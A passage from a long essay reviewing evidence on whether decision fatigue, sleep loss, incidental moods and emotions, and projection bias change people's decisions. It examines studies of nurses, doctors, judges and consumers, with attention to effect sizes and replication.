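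According to an abstract quoted by the blog Healthcare Economist, each patient a surgeon had already seen that day lowered the next patient's odds of an operation by 10.5% (95% interval 4.9% to 15.8%). At that rate, someone with a 40% chance of surgery if seen first would have about a 28% chance if seen sixth. Linköping University (2019), where the researchers worked, attributed this to surgeons' tendency to avoid big decisions late in the day.

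So tired nurses supposedly do more for patients, while tired surgeons do less. Both can be called the easy option, but only once the results are known. Andersson and colleagues consider this the main weakness of research on decision fatigue. A theory that can accommodate opposite results has not really predicted either, and the studies they list as apparently consistent with decision fatigue include one in which doctors prescribed more opioid painkillers later in the working day and another in which doctors prescribed fewer painkillers on night shifts than on day shifts.

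### A test with the predictions fixed in advance

Persson and his co-author Gustav Tinghög later joined Andersson in designing a test that could produce evidence against decision fatigue. They first explored 203,100 calls to three regional branches of Sweden's medical advice line, looking for cases where tired and rested nurses dealt with similar callers. A journal accepted the plan for their registered report in May 2024, before they had access to the new data. Those data covered 231,076 calls to 174 nurses in the autumns of 2021 and 2022.

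The two hypotheses follow from the assumption that thinking takes more effort when people are tired. A tired nurse should therefore rely more on what she already believes about similar callers.

1. A tired nurse will more often give her usual rating. The researchers defined this as the urgency level that she gave most often to other calls in the same category, such as chest pain.
2. A tired nurse will give higher urgency ratings on average, because sending someone to a doctor is safer than asking the further questions that might rule out a serious illness.

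The first hypothesis is the better test of the general idea because each nurse's habits define her default, so no one has to decide whether doing more or doing less is the easy option.

The researchers tested both hypotheses in two ways. First, they used the comparison described earlier between nurses about six and a half hours into their work and nurses who had just started, during the afternoon overlap between shifts. The same people worked both kinds of shift at different times, so the two groups were not different types of nurse. Second, they compared calls before and after a break of 8 to 40 minutes. They included only intense stretches of work, with at least five calls on each side of the break and no more than five minutes between calls.

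These restrictions removed most of the data. The largest of the four tests used 9,648 calls, about 4% of the total.

| Prediction and comparison | Calls (nurses) | Effect of fatigue (95% interval) | Bayes factor for no effect, as published | Bayes factor for no effect, against an expected d of about 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual rating, overlapping shifts | 6,158 (135) | Odds ratio 1.07 (0.94 to 1.20) | 67 | 2.4 |
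| Higher urgency, overlapping shifts | 9,648 (143) | d = 0.05 (−0.002 to 0.10) | 22 | 0.7 |
| Usual rating, before and after breaks | 2,779 (73) | Odds ratio 0.91 (0.77 to 1.06) | 26 | 11 |
| Higher urgency, before and after breaks | 3,794 (75) | d = −0.04 (−0.10 to 0.02) | 48 | 15 |

Andersson and colleagues had decided to count a Bayes factor above 10 in favour of fatigue, in any of the four tests, as support. Instead, all four favoured no effect by a factor of more than 22. Both estimates for the period before breaks were slightly opposite to what fatigue was expected to cause, with nurses giving their usual rating a little less often and rating calls as a little less urgent.

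The published Bayes factors compared no effect with a rival hypothesis that allowed for enormous effects, so the last column of the table gives factors recalculated from the published estimates and standard errors. The new rival hypothesis is that effects are roughly the size the researchers were looking for (a d of 0.2 or an odds ratio of 1.5), with smaller effects more likely than larger ones. In this comparison, the results around breaks are still good evidence for no effect, but the results from the overlapping shifts are not. The ratings of usual urgency are only slight evidence for no effect, and the average urgency ratings are slight evidence for an effect (a factor below 1 favours an effect).

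In the overlap, nurses gave their usual rating about half the time. An effect as large as the interval's upper limit, 1.20, is still possible and would raise that by four or five ratings in a hundred. Andersson and colleagues say they cannot exclude a weaker effect or one that occurs only in some settings. But they think their results rule out decision fatigue as a strong and general effect that sets in within a working day, and this seems right for work like the nurses'.

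They also looked at two outcomes without predicting how fatigue would affect them. Fatigue made no clear difference to how often nurses consulted a colleague or an outside expert. Calls were about 17 seconds longer before a break than after it, but about 17 seconds shorter for nurses at the end of a shift than for those at the start. Someone determined to find decision fatigue could have explained the longer calls by saying that tired nurses need more time to take things in, and the shorter calls by saying that they stop asking questions.

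Allan's results and the Swedish ones are closer than their conclusions. Allan and colleagues also found no effect of the total time or number of calls on a shift, which is what the overlap test measured. The two studies conflict only over breaks, where the Scottish effect was a d of about 0.2 and the Swedish interval ends at 0.02. Even that comparison is inexact, because five calls can be over within an hour, so some Swedish nurses may not have been very tired when their break came. Averaging several calls on each side of the break also hides any change from one call to the next.

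The Swedish study has other limits. Nobody measured how tired the nurses felt. The researchers inferred shifts and breaks from gaps between calls, but a nurse may have spent a gap doing paperwork. The nurses also used software that suggests questions for each symptom, which may keep a tired nurse's judgement steady. This is one possible reason why the nurses' ratings hardly changed, while people in Wiehler's Paris experiment became more impatient about their own money after a similar number of hours. Those people had no guidelines to follow, and their choices affected nobody else.

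### Why a count of positive results settles little

*Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals* (Maier, Powell and colleagues, 2025) covers 82 publications, 72 of them quantitative. Researchers reported a significant effect in 45% of their quantitative tests for decision fatigue. These effects were on diagnosis, ordering medical tests, prescribing and treatment.

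Differences between patients could help explain why 45% of results were significant, rather than the roughly 5% expected if decision fatigue did not exist and every test were sound. Many of these tests compare different times of day or positions in a queue. If sicker patients come later, a large enough set of records will show a significant difference however alert the doctors are. Such a test would easily have found a significant difference in the Swedish records, where the highest urgency rating was much more common at midnight than in the morning. Flexible analysis can also increase the number of significant results.

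The other 55% are also weak evidence against decision fatigue. If fatigue shifted every kind of medical decision by a d of 0.2, and every study compared 170 tired doctors with 170 rested ones, only about 45% of the studies would find a significant effect. The same percentage could also come from a large effect in a few settings, or from a mixture of patient differences and selective reporting.

Telling these apart would require knowing the size and direction of each effect, and some assurance that the patients were comparable. Maier and colleagues did not pool the effects into an average, which might not mean much over such different outcomes. They report that researchers had defined decision fatigue inconsistently and measured it inadequately, and they propose a new definition.

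*Intensive care physicians' experiences of decision fatigue* reports interviews with 19 doctors from three intensive care units. Mental exhaustion and its perceived effects on decisions were main themes. These accounts are good evidence that the work is exhausting, but weaker evidence that exhaustion changes decisions, because a doctor rarely finds out what she would have decided about the same patient when rested.

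### A crowded hour in an emergency department

A doctor can have too much to think about without being tired. She may be responsible for eight patients at nine in the morning, an hour into her shift, and for only two by the afternoon. If she decides differently in the morning, the cause is how many patients she has at that moment rather than the work she has already done.

Handel, Heizlsperger and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking versus Doing*, studied current load in the emergency department of the University of California, San Francisco. Their records cover 76,001 visits over two years, with every order and note timed to the second. They measured a doctor's load in three steps:

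1. They predicted how demanding each patient would be, using only what the hospital knew before a doctor took the case, such as the main complaint, the vital signs and the triage nurse's rating. A doctor's own decisions therefore could not affect the measure.
2. For each moment, they added up the predicted demands of all the patients the doctor had dealt with in the past 90 minutes.
3. They left out the patient whose care they were analysing.

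Doctors usually took the next patient on the board, so chance largely determined whether a patient got a busy doctor. Handel and colleagues compared each doctor with herself and held constant the hour of the day, the hours since her shift began, the hours left in it and her workload earlier in the shift. Their estimates therefore concern her workload at the time, and accumulated fatigue should not explain them.

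When doctors' load was in the top fifth, they ordered about 9% more diagnostic tests at a time than when it was in the bottom fifth. They ordered nearly a fifth more of the 25 most common tests and about a sixth fewer of the rarer ones. They also spent less time editing their notes. The number of medicines they ordered did not change, which makes it less likely that they ordered more tests because their patients were sicker. Handel and colleagues suggest that a doctor with little attention to spare orders the standard set of tests instead of working out which ones the patient needs.

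Doctors were also 28% more likely to admit a patient to hospital when their load was in the top tenth than when it was in the bottom tenth. Since about 24% of patients were admitted overall, this could mean a rise from, say, 21% to 27%. The additional patients admitted under high load seem to have been healthier than most of those admitted, as they were about half as likely to be rated "emergent", the second most serious triage rating. Handel and colleagues suggest that doctors who are less sure of a diagnosis admit people to be safe.

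The 28% figure is less certain than the results on tests. For admissions, the researchers used the highest load a doctor reached during the patient's visit. Patients who need admission may well stay longer, which gives more time for a high peak, so some of the link could arise because admission raises the measured load. The additional patients were relatively healthy, which suggests this isn't the whole explanation. Handel and colleagues also found that the department was seldom close to full, so a shortage of beds is unlikely to explain the link.

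This is better evidence of a change in medical decisions than most of the research on decision fatigue, and the change is towards what is usual, as Andersson's first hypothesis predicts. But it is caused by crowding, so it should end when the crowding does. It also doesn't depend only on the doctor's mental state. With eight patients waiting, a doctor could choose to order a standard set of tests at once because that may be the quickest way to get everyone seen.

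### What lost sleep does

The evidence for an effect of lost sleep is stronger than for a long day of decisions, though it mainly shows that lost sleep worsens performance. Researchers can keep volunteers awake and test the same people after a normal night, so they don't have to search records for a fair comparison. But volunteers know how they slept, and may expect to do badly after a night awake.

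The most dependable finding is that sleep loss impairs the ability to hold back an action. *A meta-analytic investigation of the effect of sleep deprivation on inhibitory control* combines 24 studies with 712 people and reports a moderate impairment on two tasks. In one, people press a button for most signals but must not press it for a few. In the other, they must cancel a movement they have already begun. By convention, "moderate" means about half a standard deviation, which is several times the average effect in the large tests of ego depletion. But errors on these tasks are slips, and they don't show that sleep loss changes what people want.

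It is much less clear whether sleep loss makes people take more risks. *Examining the Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Decision-Making*, a review of 25 articles with 2,276 participants, reports that 16 found that people made worse decisions after losing sleep. Many found more risk-taking, while studies that found no significant effect tended to use economic tasks. *Fear/Anxiety and Sleep Deprivation Combine to Predict Courage* cites another review, in which 25 of 32 studies linked sleep deprivation to riskier decisions. Both figures are counts of results, so they have the same weakness as the count for decision fatigue.

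Experiments disagree on whether lost sleep makes people take more risks or fewer. Many use a game in which each pump of a virtual balloon adds to a player's winnings, but the player loses them if the balloon bursts. *Sleep deprivation alters utilization of negative feedback in risky decision-making* describes an experiment in which moderately sleepy people pumped more and burst more balloons. In *Time of Day and Sleep Deprivation Effects on Risky Decision Making*, people who had been awake for 29.5 hours took significantly less risk in pursuit of gains, and their avoidance of losses did not reliably change. Risk-taking in that experiment also peaked around midday, so researchers who test rested people at noon and sleepless people at dawn may mistake an effect of the body clock for an effect of lost sleep.

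Losing more sleep does not always have a larger effect. The review of 25 articles describes a study in which several short nights made people take more risks in a card game, while a whole night without sleep made no significant difference.

Ordinary short nights seem to have little effect on choices about money. In *Framing effect, probability distortion, and gambling tendency without feedback*, two nights of restricted sleep did not change how willing people were to gamble or how they treated probabilities. It also did not make them more susceptible to the framing effect, the tendency to choose differently when the same outcomes are described as gains or as losses. The researchers note that earlier experiments often used more extreme sleep loss, and that publication bias is likely in such a young field.

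*Partial sleep deprivation impacts impulsive action but not impulsive decision-making* (2016) tested 34 people after six hours in bed a night and after nine. With less sleep, they were worse at holding back a response, but they took no more risk in the balloon game and were no more impatient for money. This matches the rest of the evidence, but the experiment was too small to settle whether short sleep affects patience. *Deprivation Has Inconsistent Effects on Delay Discounting* estimates that a study testing each person twice needs about 90 people to reliably detect a standardized effect of 0.3. With 34 people, the effect would have to be about 0.5 to be detected as reliably.

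Sleep loss may interfere with learning from results more than it changes people's taste for risk. Sleep-deprived people are slower to learn which decks to choose in the Iowa Gambling Task, according to the introduction to the study of negative feedback. The University of Ottawa describes an experiment in which 24 hours without sleep weakened the brain's response to the outcomes of risky choices. In the experiment on two short nights, people got no feedback to learn from, and their choices did not change. This explanation is plausible, but a weaker response in a brain scan does not show that people decided differently, and the experiments also differed in how much sleep people lost.

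There is less evidence on social choices, but it is more striking. Researchers at Berkeley asked healthy adults how willing they were to help others, once after eight hours of sleep and once after a night without any. Sleep Education reports that 78% of them were less willing after the sleepless night. If lost sleep had no effect and everyone's answers varied a little, about half would have been less willing anyway. If the changes in willingness were normally distributed, 78% would correspond to an average fall of about 0.8 standard deviations of those changes.

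Medical News Today adds that the decline remained after the researchers controlled for mood, attention and willingness to make an effort, which makes it less likely that people were just too tired to help. But the study was small, and its questionnaire measured only what people said they would do. If larger experiments find the same decline in actual help, it would be a better example for Doris than any of the hunger results, since few people would consider a bad night's sleep a reason to refuse to help a stranger.

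There is much more research on how sleep loss makes people feel. *Sleep loss and emotion*, a meta-analysis of more than fifty years of experiments, covers 154 studies and 5,717 people. Lost sleep might also change choices indirectly, through mood.

We can't tell from the Swedish result how well a nurse rates calls at five in the morning after a day without sleep. The comparison separates hours of work from hours awake, because the nurses' shifts overlapped in the early afternoon, when even the fresh ones had probably been awake for most of the morning.

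## Whether moods and emotions carry over to unrelated decisions

People who have slept badly may be less willing to help a stranger because they are in a bad mood. Psychologists would call this an incidental influence of mood, or carry-over. To test for it, researchers usually produce a feeling with a film, a memory or a smell. They then ask participants for an unrelated judgement, often pretending that this is part of someone else's study.

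### Sunshine and life satisfaction

In the 1983 experiment with the small, dark room, students described a happy or sad event, which put them in a good or bad mood. Schwarz and Clore (2003) explain that they chose this method because it favoured the rival theory, that moods work through memory, and was therefore a harder test of their own theory.

The second experiment in *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* used the weather. An interviewer phoned 84 people on sunny or rainy days, pretended to be calling from another city, and asked how happy and satisfied they were with their lives. People were less satisfied on rainy days, unless the interviewer had first mentioned the weather. Mentioning the weather apparently had the same effect as blaming the room.

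The design is clever, but each of its six groups had only about 14 people. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, gives the standard deviation of the satisfaction ratings as about 1.69 points. With groups that small, a difference between two of them had to be at least about 1.3 points on a ten-point scale to be significant, so the experiment could only have detected a very large effect of the weather. The rainy-day calls presumably also came from only a few days, which may have differed from the sunny ones in other ways.

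Much larger surveys have found far weaker effects of weather on life satisfaction. In 2013 Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless matched the answers of more than a million Americans to the weather on the day of their interview. Most weather conditions made no detectable difference, and the few effects they found were tiny. John Feddersen and colleagues compared the same Australians' answers across repeated interviews. They found an effect of the day's weather, but it was much smaller than the 1983 result would require.

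Data Colada considers several possible reasons why the Australian survey and Schwarz and Clore's study got different results. People in the survey answered other questions before the one about life satisfaction, so they may already have attributed their mood to something else. But the people Schwarz and Clore phoned were hours into a rainy day, and had presumably also judged other things before the call, such as their friends and classes. The survey answers were not too noisy to show an effect either, because their standard deviation (1.52) was slightly smaller than in Schwarz and Clore's study.

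The weather may hardly change people's moods, in which case these surveys provide little evidence about the effects of mood. In 2017, Stevie Yap and colleagues avoided this problem by changing people's moods directly in most of their nine tests, which used larger samples than the original experiments. They found that mood had small and inconsistent effects on life satisfaction.

People's satisfaction rises and falls with their feelings in everyday life. *Affect and satisfaction time dependency*, which reports repeated measurements of both, describes the overlap as far from negligible but says the two may have a common source. For example, someone who has just heard that she may lose her job feels worse and also has reason to be less satisfied with her life.

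The same mood can push different judgements in opposite directions. Västfjäll and colleagues describe an experiment in which people put in an unpleasant room were less satisfied with their lives in general, but more satisfied with their own housing, than people put in a pleasant one, presumably because their housing compared well with the unpleasant room. Such an effect would be hard to predict for any particular decision, and even harder for the person making the decision to correct.

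### Sadness, disgust and the price of a set of pens

Rating one's life involves no money, and people might ignore a leftover feeling when money is at stake. To test this, Lerner, Small and Loewenstein (*Heart Strings and Purse Strings*) had 199 people, most of them students, watch one of three film clips, each about four minutes long. One showed the death of a boy's mentor, another a man using a filthy toilet, and the third fish on the Great Barrier Reef. The participants then put a price on a set of highlighter pens in what they thought was a separate study by an economist.

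Half the participants already had the pens. On each of 28 lines, they chose whether to keep them or sell them for a stated amount, which ranged from $0.50 to $14. The other half chose on each line whether to get the pens or the money. Participants received what they had chosen on one line, picked at random, so they could not gain by misstating how much the pens were worth to them.

People usually demand more to give up something they own than they would forgo to get it, which economists call the endowment effect. Among the neutral participants, who had watched the fish, sellers asked for an average of $4.80 and choosers valued the pens at an average of $3.70. Sadness reversed the pattern. Sad sellers accepted less than neutral sellers (a Cohen's d of about 0.7, calculated from the published test statistics), while sad choosers valued the pens more than neutral choosers did (about 0.5). Disgust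 lowered both prices.

Lerner and colleagues had predicted this because they thought each emotion comes with a goal. Disgust makes people want to get rid of what they have and avoid taking in anything new, whereas sadness makes them want to change their circumstances, either by selling something or by acquiring it. A bad mood that made everything seem worthless would not explain why sad people valued the pens more.

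The comparison with the neutral group is flawed because the groups did different writing tasks. After the film, sad and disgusted participants wrote about how they would feel in the situation it showed, while neutral participants wrote about their daily activities. Writing about oneself in a painful situation may have effects of its own. The comparison between sad and disgusted participants is cleaner, because both did the same kind of writing after an unpleasant film. Sad choosers set much higher prices than disgusted choosers (d of about 0.9), but sad and disgusted sellers set similar prices.

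None of the participants guessed that the researchers were testing whether the film affected their prices. If the effect is real, it changed what people did with real money and is a good example of what Doris calls a defeater.

The size of the effect is less certain. Each group had about 33 people, so a difference had to be close to half a standard deviation to be statistically significant. The finding that sad people valued the pens more barely met that threshold (p = 0.05). Lerner and colleagues mention a second study that confirmed the results for selling prices. A later replication in a different setting also found that sad people pay more, with a pooled effect a little under half a standard deviation, but two experiments are limited evidence.

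### Fear, anger and risk

*Fear, anger, and risk* is the main source for the claim that fear makes people cautious while anger makes them bold. Only the last of its four studies made participants afraid or angry. The other three compared people who are generally fearful or irritable, so they can't show what happens when someone who is normally calm gets angry. Some of the p-values were also just above 0.05.

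Lu, Efendic and Feldman repeated the first three studies with 780 Americans in a registered report, *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments* (2025). People rated how much more or less likely they were than others of their age and sex to experience each of 23 events, such as having a heart attack or doubling their income. They also chose between a programme that would save a fixed number of people in a pandemic and one that might save everybody or nobody.

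The table shows how answers changed, in scale points, when a person scored one point higher on a trait and the same on the other two. The traits have different scales, so figures in different rows are not comparable.

| Trait | Expecting good events | Expecting to avoid bad events | Preferring the risky programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.68 | −0.20 | 0.42 |
| Fear | −0.19 | −0.22 | −0.08 (not significant) |
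| Happiness | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.14 |

Irritable people were more willing to gamble and expected more good things to happen to them, as Lerner and Keltner's account predicts. But they also thought bad events were more likely, and people ordinarily use "risks" to mean bad events. Fearful people were more pessimistic but no less willing to gamble.

Even the finding that irritable people are optimistic depends on adjusting for fear and unhappiness. Irritable people also tend to be fearful (r = 0.54) and unhappy, and without the adjustment, Lu and colleagues found that they were slightly more pessimistic overall (r = −0.15). The adjusted figures describe the few people who are unusually irritable but no more fearful or unhappy than average.

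Lu and colleagues also measured hope, which is pleasant but, like fear, involves uncertainty and little sense of control. If uncertainty and control determine how people judge risk, hopeful people should judge ambiguous events much as fearful people do. Instead, they were more optimistic, as one would expect if judgments depend on whether a feeling is pleasant.

There is much more evidence about induced fear. Wake, Wormwood and Satpute (2020), in *The influence of fear on risk taking*, combined 136 results from 9,544 people. In every case, the fear or anxiety was unrelated to the risk. More fearful people took fewer risks or judged risks to be greater, with an average correlation of 0.22. This average includes people with anxiety disorders, for whom the link was strongest. In experiments that aroused fear, the average correlation was about 0.15, equivalent to a d of 0.3. If half of calm people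 would accept some gamble, an effect of that size means about 38% of frightened people would.

The p-values in these studies clustered near zero, which suggests that publication bias did not create the effect. But the correlations ranged from −0.52 (frightened people took more risks) to 0.84, and Wake and colleagues could explain little of this variation. Studies in which the groups differed most in reported fear did not find larger effects on risk, although Loewenstein's theory implies that stronger fear should matter more. Comparing separate studies is a crude test of this prediction, since the studies differ in many other ways.

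One of their comparisons bears on Lerner and Keltner's account, which predicts that frightened people should differ more from angry people than from people in a neutral state. The average correlation was 0.13 in comparisons with angry people and 0.25 in comparisons with neutral ones. The difference was not reliable, but there was no sign of a wider gap between fear and anger.

*Emotions and financial risk-taking in the lab* (2023) reports a similar result for decisions about money. Across 26 articles, induced fear made people slightly more risk-averse, while anger, sadness and happiness had no effect on average. Reviews of other sets of experiments do not all agree about anger, so it may matter in some kinds of decision. Of these emotions, only fear has a fairly consistent average effect on risk-taking.

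Fear itself may not cause the caution. In a typical experiment, people who watch a frightening film report more fear and also make different choices, and the researchers conclude that fear changed the choices. In *Do emotional carryover effects carry over?*, Masters, Lloyd and Starmer (2024) checked whether the people who felt more fear were the ones who chose differently. Some participants watched a tense scene from *The Shining*, others watched real news reports about the BSE ("mad cow") crisis, and a control group watched the Great Barrier Reef clip. Everyone then priced two lottery tickets, one with an even chance of winning £12 and another whose odds they didn't know.

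Both kinds of film affected the prices, and the news reports had the stronger effect, particularly when the odds were unknown. But the effects appeared only in men, and how frightened people said they were did not predict their prices. The news reports aroused a mixture of feelings, and Masters and colleagues could not trace the reports' effect to any emotion they measured. People may describe their feelings poorly, or the films may have worked in another way, such as by making people think about bad outcomes. Earlier research had reported differences between men and women, so the split by sex was not arbitrary, but an effect in only half the participants needs replication.

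### Disgust and moral judgement

In 2008 Simone Schnall and colleagues reported that disgust makes people judge wrongdoing more harshly. In one of their four experiments, participants rated how wrong various acts were while near a foul-smelling spray, and in another they did so at a filthy desk. Disgusted participants gave harsher ratings, though in most of the experiments the effect appeared mainly in those who pay close attention to their bodily sensations. The finding interested philosophers because a bad smell is not a reason to judge an act more wrong.

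The finding that disgust makes moral judgments harsher has not held up well. In 2015 Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined 50 published and unpublished studies and found an average effect of 0.11 standard deviations, which fell to about zero after they corrected for publication bias. Disgusting smells and tastes seemed to have a larger effect than films or dirty rooms. In one of the best-known taste experiments, which had fewer than 60 participants, students who drank something bitter judged acts more harshly than students who drank water or something sweet. But in 2020 Eric Ghelfi and colleagues published a replication from 11 laboratories, with 1,137 participants, that did not confirm the effect.

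Others had proposed that disgust makes people behave less ethically themselves. In *Does Disgust Increase Unethical Behavior?*, Kugler, Noussair and Hatch repeated three experiments that had supported this idea, with 1,239 participants. They used three ways of arousing disgust and three measures of unethical behaviour, and found no effect in any of the experiments.

Even if the uncorrected average of 0.11 standard deviations were right, disgust would seldom change a verdict. Suppose people rate an act from 1 (perfectly all right) to 7 (extremely wrong), a rating above 4 counts as calling it wrong, and ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5. Disgust would then raise ratings by about a sixth of a point. Someone who would have rated the act 5.5 would rate it nearly 5.7, which is still a verdict of wrong. The verdict would change only for people who would otherwise have rated the act at or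 just below 4.

How many people the smell leads to call an act wrong, when they otherwise would not, depends on the act. If ratings follow a bell curve with an average of 5.5, about 84% of people call the act wrong without the smell and 87% with it. If opinion is evenly divided, with an average of 4, the share rises from 50% to about 54%. The philosopher Joshua May argues that the disgust experiments do not show that people's moral views depend on disgust if they only show people rating an act they already condemn slightly more harshly.

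The objection is weaker when the decision is a matter of degree. A judge who considers a crime slightly worse may impose a slightly longer sentence, and the defendant serves the extra time even though the verdict is the same.

### Football results and court sentences

Ozkan Eren and Naci Mocan reported in 2018 that juvenile court judges in Louisiana imposed longer sentences in the week after the state's best-known college football team lost a game it had been expected to win. They examined sentences from 1996 to 2012. Unexpected wins made no difference, and neither did losses in games that had been expected to be close.

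This works as a natural experiment because betting odds show what people expected, whether a favourite then loses is largely luck, and the loss is unrelated to how serious the following week's cases are. The effect came from judges who had studied at the team's university, which makes disappointment a likely cause. Eren and Mocan also found no sign that the behaviour of defendants or lawyers explained it.

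A strong team suffers few upset defeats, so the result depends on a small number of weekends, however many cases the courts heard. Fans who watch their team lose may also drink more or sleep badly, which could explain the result without any effect of emotion. There were also many possible patterns to test, across wins and losses, expected and unexpected results, and different groups of judges and defendants, so one could have appeared by chance. The finding is a plausible example of emotion carrying over to an unrelated decision, but it needs confirmation from another state.

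Financial markets provide weaker evidence. Lerner and colleagues cite work by David Hirshleifer, Tyler Shumway and others that links the weather to stock returns. But nobody measured the traders' moods, and many of the people who move prices on an exchange live in cities with different weather. Sunshine also had little effect on the answers of a million Americans, so mood is not an obvious explanation.

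### Leftover feelings and relevant ones

The average effects do not clearly show that a feeling about a decision affects it more than a feeling left over from something else. Such a difference is plausible, because people who treat feelings as evidence have no reason to discount a feeling about the decision itself. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined more than a hundred studies of messages, such as health warnings, that use fear to make people act on a danger. The average effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour was d = 0.29, almost the same as the 0.3 for leftover fear and risk.

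The two figures measure different outcomes, and a warning about smoking also informs the reader, so even part of the 0.29 may come from the information rather than from fear. A direct test would make two groups equally afraid, one about the decision and the other about something unrelated, and then give both the same choice. The Dundee experiment on hunger comes closer to this comparison. It found that hunger's effect on impatience was about twice as large for food as for money or music.

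Research on generosity often mixes leftover feelings with feelings about the decision itself. *The relationship between sadness and prosocial behavior* (Fan and Cheng, 2025) combined 41 studies with 10,173 participants and found that sadder people were slightly more helpful (r = 0.13, or a d of about 0.26). Individual studies differed widely, with correlations ranging at least from −0.46 to 0.64. The average may also reflect sadness that wasn't left over from something else, so it can't isolate the effect of leftover sadness. *The Impact of Incidental Emotion on Prosocial Behavior* (2025), which covers only leftover emotions, describes the earlier results as inconsistent.

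Leftover feelings may also matter more when the stakes are real. Wake and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.30 between fear and caution when people could win money or something else tangible, and 0.16 when they could not. They suggest that decisions about real money stir up feelings of their own. Some of the studies with real rewards compared anxious patients with healthy people, however, so the difference may not apply to temporary fear.

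A mood can also change how someone makes a choice without changing what she picks. In *Negative affect influences the computations underlying food choice in bulimia nervosa*, 25 women with bulimia and 21 without it chose foods once in a bad mood and once in a neutral one. Their choices did not differ between moods, but in the bad mood the women with bulimia were more inclined to consider how tasty a food was before how healthy it was. With so few participants, the researchers could have missed a small change in the choices.

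The best-supported of the classic findings is that fear makes people more cautious, by around 0.3 standard deviations in experiments and possibly less in decisions about money. Sadness may have a larger effect on prices, but far fewer people have been tested. Mood probably affects life satisfaction a little, anger has no dependable effect on risk-taking, and disgust seems to have almost no effect on moral judgement. Doris can therefore still use leftover emotions as examples of defeaters, though a frightened investor would be a better example than someone whose disgust affects a moral judgement. An effect of 0.3 standard deviations would change at most about one in eight of the investor's yes-or-no decisions if it always pushed the same way, and fewer when she already had a clear preference.

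## Whether people foresee and notice the influence of their bodily state

An investor who has just had a fright on the road could put off her decision until the next day, but she will do so only if she notices that fear is affecting her or has learned to expect it. In his argument from unnoticed influences, Doris assumes that people often fail to notice such effects. According to Loewenstein, they also fail to foresee them, because of what he calls the hot-cold empathy gap. People in a hot state, gripped by a strong need or emotion, tend to misjudge what they would want or do in a cold state, when they are free of it, and vice versa. In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) give the example of people who announce after a huge dinner that they will skip breakfast, then eat it as usual the next morning.

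### A formula for the error

Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, argue that people know which way their wants will change but underestimate by how much. They call this projection bias, and in its simplest form they write it as:

ũ(c, s | s′) = (1 − α)u(c, s) + αu(c, s′)

Here c is what the person will consume, s is the state she will be in when she consumes it, and s′ is her state now. u(c, s) is the true value of c in that future state, u(c, s′) is its value in her present state, and ũ is her prediction of u(c, s). The weight α, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the bias (unrelated to the α in earlier formulas). She predicts perfectly if α is 0, and assumes that she will always want what she wants now if α is 1.

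Suppose a bag of crisps is worth 10 to a woman when she is hungry and 2 when she is full, and her bias is one half. If she is hungry now and choosing for a time when she will be full, she predicts a value of ½ × 2 + ½ × 10 = 6. She also predicts 6 if she is full now and choosing for a time when she will be hungry.

Whether this leads to a mistake depends on the alternative. If the alternative is an apple worth 4 to her whether she is hungry or full, then when hungry she orders crisps for a time when she would rather have the apple. If the apple is worth 7, then when full she orders the apple for a time when she would rather have the crisps.

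### Snacks chosen a week ahead

Read and van Leeuwen tested such predictions on 200 people at their workplaces in Amsterdam. They asked each person to choose a free snack that would arrive in a week. The options were fruit or something less healthy, such as crisps or a chocolate bar. They approached some people just after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when most would be hungry, and promised to bring the snack at one of the same two times of day. The table shows how many chose an unhealthy snack.

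| | Will be hungry when it arrives | Will be full when it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry when choosing | 78% | 42% |
| Full when choosing | 56% | 26% |

People took their future hunger into account, since those who expected to be hungry chose more unhealthy snacks. But their present hunger also shifted their choices, by about 19 percentage points on average (95% interval roughly 6 to 32, calculated from the published statistics), even though it had no bearing on what they would want a week later.

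The figures also give a rough estimate of the bias. People whose state would be the same on both occasions had no change to predict, so their choices can serve as the standard. By that standard, future hunger should raise the share of unhealthy snacks by 52 points, from 26% to 78%. Among people who chose when full, the share rose by only 30 points, so they missed 22 of the 52, which corresponds to an α of about 0.4. Those who chose when hungry missed 16 of the 52, an α of about 0.3. Both estimates are approximate because the percentage of people who choose a snack is not the same as the value they place on it. Read and van Leeuwen describe differences of 30 and 36 points as the empathy gaps, but those are the changes people did allow for, and the gaps are the 22 and 16 points they missed.

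One weakness is that office workers are more tired as well as hungrier at five o'clock than at two, and tiredness could make a chocolate bar more appealing.

A week later the researchers came back with all the snacks and let everyone choose again. About seven in ten of those who had picked fruit switched to something unhealthy, while only about one in twenty switched the other way. Read and van Leeuwen attribute this to people being readier to demand self-control of themselves next week than today, rather than to another failure of foresight. People who were hungry on both occasions could have used their current appetite to predict what they would want, yet most of the few who had picked fruit still switched. Read and van Leeuwen compare them to smokers who know how strong the craving is but promise to quit after one last cigarette.

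### Buying for today's weather

Being too hot or too cold is also a bodily state, and buyers cannot control the weather that affects it. *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders* (Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang, 2007) estimates that buyers of cold-weather items are 3.95% more likely to return them if it is 30°F colder on the day of the order. This effect is small, adding less than one return per 100 items if 20 would otherwise come back. But returns suggest that people changed their minds. A rise in orders on cold days would not show this, since cold weather might simply remind people that they need a coat.

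In *The Psychological Effect of Weather on Car Purchases*, Busse, Pope and colleagues (2015) analysed more than 40 million vehicle transactions. In an earlier version of the work, *Projection Bias in the Car and Housing Markets*, they report that the weather on the day of purchase strongly affected whether people chose a convertible, a four-wheel drive or a black car. They also found that a swimming pool or central air conditioning added more to the price of a house if the buyer agreed the purchase in summer than in winter, even though the buyer would own the house in both seasons.

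Loewenstein and colleagues argue that projection bias should make people buy too many things whose appeal varies from day to day, such as convertibles. A person with only one chance to buy a convertible is as likely to pass up a car she would have enjoyed as to buy one she won't. But most people have many chances, and buying a car is easier than undoing the purchase, so someone who sensibly declines on nine dull days may still buy on the tenth, when the sun is out.

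The day's weather may instead affect purchases of long-lasting goods through attention. *Daily Temperature and Sales of Energy-using Durables* found that shops sold more air conditioners on hot days and fewer tumble dryers on hot, windy days, while sales of appliances that are equally useful in any weather did not change. On hot days, people also searched less before buying an air conditioner and bought less efficient models. The researchers point out that theories of memory and attention can explain these results. A buyer may know how much she will want cool air in October but not think about October when she buys.

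### Sexual arousal

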